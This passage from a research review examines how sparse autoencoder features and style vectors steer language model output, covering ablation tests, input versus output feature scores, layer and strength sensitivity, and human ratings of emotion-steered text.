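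Here $M$ and $E$ stand for Mandarin and English, and $\mathbf{e}$ is the part of the difference that the SAE misses.

Suppose 100 perpendicular features each contribute a length of 1. Their sum has a length of 10, and each feature has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with it. To move the vector as far with one feature as with the whole sum, a researcher has to push that feature to ten times its normal contribution and leave the other 99 unchanged. Such a state probably didn't arise in training, so a weak response wouldn't show that the feature is meaningless.

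Being a sum of many features can't fully explain the contrast direction's effect. The difference between two random web texts is also such a sum, and those directions had little effect at small angles. It seems to matter that the features in the contrast direction belong together, since averaging over 30 pairs keeps the changes that the pairs share and cancels most of the rest.

A direct test would rebuild the contrast direction from SAE features alone, leaving out $\mathbf{e}$, and rotate towards that. If the rebuilt direction works as well as the original, the SAE has captured what matters, and adding the features one by one would show how many the effect requires. If it behaves like a random direction, the SAE has missed the important part, which is in $\mathbf{e}$. Until someone runs that test, the result is good evidence that a single SAE feature is a poor way to control a whole category,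 and weaker evidence that the dictionary is wrong.

It would also help to test the features that a contrast ranks highest. The researchers chose features that were strongly active on a prompt or on the opposite side, and some of those may be active on almost any text.

### Removing the specialist features

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, which supplied the matched forms discussed earlier, includes an ablation test of its specialist features. The researcher set one specialist at a time to zero at one of four layers and reran the model. Random features and specialists from other categories served as controls.

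Outside mathematics, the tests covered two forms for Python, three for formal English and three for other languages, each at four layers, for a total of 32 conditions per model. Removing the specialist changed the output in 3 of these conditions for GPT-2 small and 4 for Gemma 2 9B. Mathematics had three forms and 12 conditions, and the output changed in 4 of them for GPT-2 small and 2 for Gemma 2 9B.

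The largest effects were for foreign languages. Removing a German specialist at layer 10 of GPT-2 small changed the most probable next token on about 58% of prompts, and removing a Spanish one at layer 37 of Gemma changed it on about 91%. Each form had 12 prompts, so those figures correspond to 7 and 11 prompts, and one prompt shifts a figure by about 8 percentage points.

For formal English, the rate was at or near zero at every layer. This is weak evidence about whether the models use a formality feature, because the prompts tested factual recall. The most formal version of one prompt begins "Historical records indicate that George Washington was born in the year", a casual version begins "So Washington was born way back in", and the correct continuation of both is 1732. A model could lose all information about register and still answer correctly. A better test would be to have the model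 write several sentences and have readers rate how formal they are.

The Python prompts are more suitable because some stop in the middle of a program, as in `return x *`. But the nearby tokens almost determine the answer, and a model may be able to copy the variable's name without using any feature for code in general.

Removing a specialist generally changed the model's confidence more than its choice of token. For example, if the probability of the best token falls from 60% to 45% and that of the next best rises to 30%, the output is the same. Counting only changed tokens would miss this effect. But a researcher who measures only confidence may report that an intervention succeeded even though the text didn't change.

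The researcher also checked whether a specialist's activation predicted a correct answer. Outside mathematics, the correlation was significant in 1 of 32 conditions for GPT-2 small and none for Gemma. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 32.

### Features that detect and features that drive

A contrast ranks features by when they fire, which depends on the encoder direction $\mathbf{e}_i$, but what a feature adds to the residual stream depends on the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. The usual SAE training objective has no term for the model's next-token prediction. A feature can therefore detect code very well while adding almost nothing that later layers use to produce code.

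Arad and colleagues measured the two roles separately. They applied the logit lens to each feature's decoder direction and listed the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that also appear on this list. For the output score, they steered the model strongly with the feature after the neutral words "In my experience," and looked at the best-placed token from the list:

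$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

Here $r$ is the token's rank among all $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary and $p$ is its probability.

They scored 100 random features at each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each network, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between scored low on both, and few features at any layer scored high on both.

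A layer 8 feature that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering strongly with it produced "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The hair feature, at layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. So an input feature gives later layers information about the text, and it can affect the output by promoting a word that would follow the one it detects. The GPT-2 feature for the word "corporate" may work similarly, since it promotes "sponsorship" and "restructuring".

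Both scores depend on lists of tokens. This works better for a topic such as hair than for a style such as guardedness, which doesn't correspond to any list of 20 tokens. A middle-layer feature for guardedness could score low on both and still affect the choice of grammar and content over a whole paragraph.

The choice of features affects steering. Arad and colleagues tested an instruction-trained Gemma 2 9B on the AxBench benchmark, which combines ratings of whether the text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the user's instruction.

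| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, no selection by output score | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| LoRA, a small set of trained extra weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The last three rows come from AxBench, which also reported scores of 0.191 and 0.140 for SAE steering. Arad and colleagues compare their own best scores with those two scores to claim a two- to threefold improvement. Compared with their own unselected features, the gain is 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

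Telling the model what to write scored about twice as high as the best SAE steering, and asking is the obvious way to get a corporate announcement. Steering is useful here because it gives evidence about the model's internals, which an instruction doesn't. A researcher could also combine the two by asking the model for a corporate announcement and ablating the candidate feature while it writes. If readers find the result less corporate, the feature helps to carry out the instruction.

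The difference in means did worse than selected SAE features on AxBench, although it did much better in the rotation experiment. The two results are compatible because the rotation experiment measured how much the model's later activations changed, while AxBench rated whether the text changed as intended. AxBench also takes its concepts from SAE features, which may favour SAE steering.

### Choosing features from what the model writes

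Cho and colleagues try to find features that drive the output by looking at the tokens the model generates instead of the text it reads. They correlate each feature's activation on the generated tokens with whether the answer was correct. They then steer with the feature that has the highest positive correlation, either overall or in each layer.

Steering Gemma 2 2B at every layer raised its MMLU accuracy from 52.2% to 56.3% and its score for refusing harmful requests on HarmBench, a safety test, from 44.6% to 67.5%. It didn't help with multi-step arithmetic. Choosing features from all tokens, including the prompt, gave worse results on every task, which supports choosing them from the generated text alone.

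Choosing features by their correlation with success can still select a cue, such as output format. Gemma often answered MMLU questions with something other than the letters A to D, and some of the selected features were related to structured output, so part of the gain came from answering in the right format.

The method could work for corporate style if a researcher replaced correct answers with readers' ratings of how corporate each generated text is. It would have the same weakness, because a feature for the word "stakeholders" would correlate with the ratings, and steering with it would make the model use that word more often. A feature can also be active while the model writes because it responds to the words the model has just written. Cho and colleagues leave a comparison with prompting to future work.

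### How sensitive steering is to layer and strength

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tried to reproduce the main Claude 3 Sonnet results in Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs for all 32 of its layers. The basic effects appeared. Given the prompt "My favorite drink is", the unsteered model continued with a margarita. When steered with a coffee feature at layer 18 and a strength of 2, it continued with coffee.

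Steering changed the form of the text as well as its topic. Steering with a list feature at a strength of 15 turned a description of photosynthesis into a labelled list. Steering with a feature for phrases like "would have" filled plain answers with conditional statements, which resemble one element of guarded prose.

Small changes in strength could have odd effects:

- A feature for coffee and health produced coffee at a strength of 5. At 6 the model's favourite drink was hot tea, with coffee only afterwards, and at 8 the grammar began to break down.
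- A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis at 2.
- A feature labelled as concerning pigeons and airborne topics produced the American robin at strengths of 2, 5 and 10.

The continuations use a single random seed, so any slight disturbance could have caused a switch from baseball to soccer. Repeating each setting with many seeds, and with a random direction for comparison, would show whether the switch is specific to the feature. Ronge and colleagues present selected examples and don't estimate how often steering fails.

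They found that steering worked best in the middle layers, was chaotic in early ones and had little influence in late ones. Arad and colleagues found the best features for steering in late layers. The scale of $\alpha$ may explain part of the disagreement. Activations grow with depth, so a fixed strength changes them proportionally less in late layers, whereas Arad and colleagues scaled the strength to the activations at each layer. Comparisons of steering effects across layers should also scale the strength this way.

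One example also shows why successful steering can't replace the tests for cues. A layer 29 feature labeled "references to coffee" fires on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues steered against this feature and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". The feature does affect the output, but the effect concerns a string of letters rather than coffee.

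### Can readers perceive a style vector?

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge steered text. They tested six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. They also count formality as a style but didn't test it, and the study doesn't cover corporate writing.

They computed the vectors from about 54,000 labelled Reddit comments. For each layer, the vector is the mean activation for one emotion minus the average of the means for the other categories. They added $\lambda$ times this vector at every layer of a version of Llama 3 8B, with eight values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.35.

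The model responded to 19 prompts, such as a request to comment on a customer's review of a business. After exclusions, 190 native English speakers remained, ten for each prompt. Each rated 48 texts from 0 to 7 for all six emotions and for comprehensibility.

| Target emotion | Mean rating at $\lambda = 0$ | Mean rating at $\lambda = 0.35$ |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
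| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Readers perceived the intended emotion more strongly in five of the six cases. The effect of the vector's strength depended on the target emotion. The rating for joy peaked at 4.63 at $\lambda = 0.30$ and was lower at $\lambda = 0.35$. No condition used a random vector, but the vectors for the other emotions served a similar purpose.

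Steering strength had a larger effect on comprehensibility than on any of the emotion ratings (partial eta squared of 0.488, against 0.291 for disgust, the highest of the six emotions). Diallo and colleagues recommend a moderate $\lambda$ of about 0.15, which strengthened the emotions while keeping the text easy to understand. They stopped at 0.35 because stronger steering often made the text incoherent.

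An automatic classifier agreed with readers about most emotions but largely missed anger. Its anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2 on a scale up to 1, and its disgust score rose instead. A classifier for corporate style could make similar mistakes, such as scoring text on its jargon and missing evasiveness.

The study didn't include texts prompted with a plain request for the emotion, so it can't show whether steering is better than an instruction. Its design would transfer well to corporate style. Readers could rate jargon, impersonality and guardedness separately, along with comprehensibility, for texts produced by steering, by a random vector of equal length and by a plain request. They should also check whether the texts keep the facts, because a steered layoff notice might sound more guarded only because it no longer mentions how many people lost their jobs.
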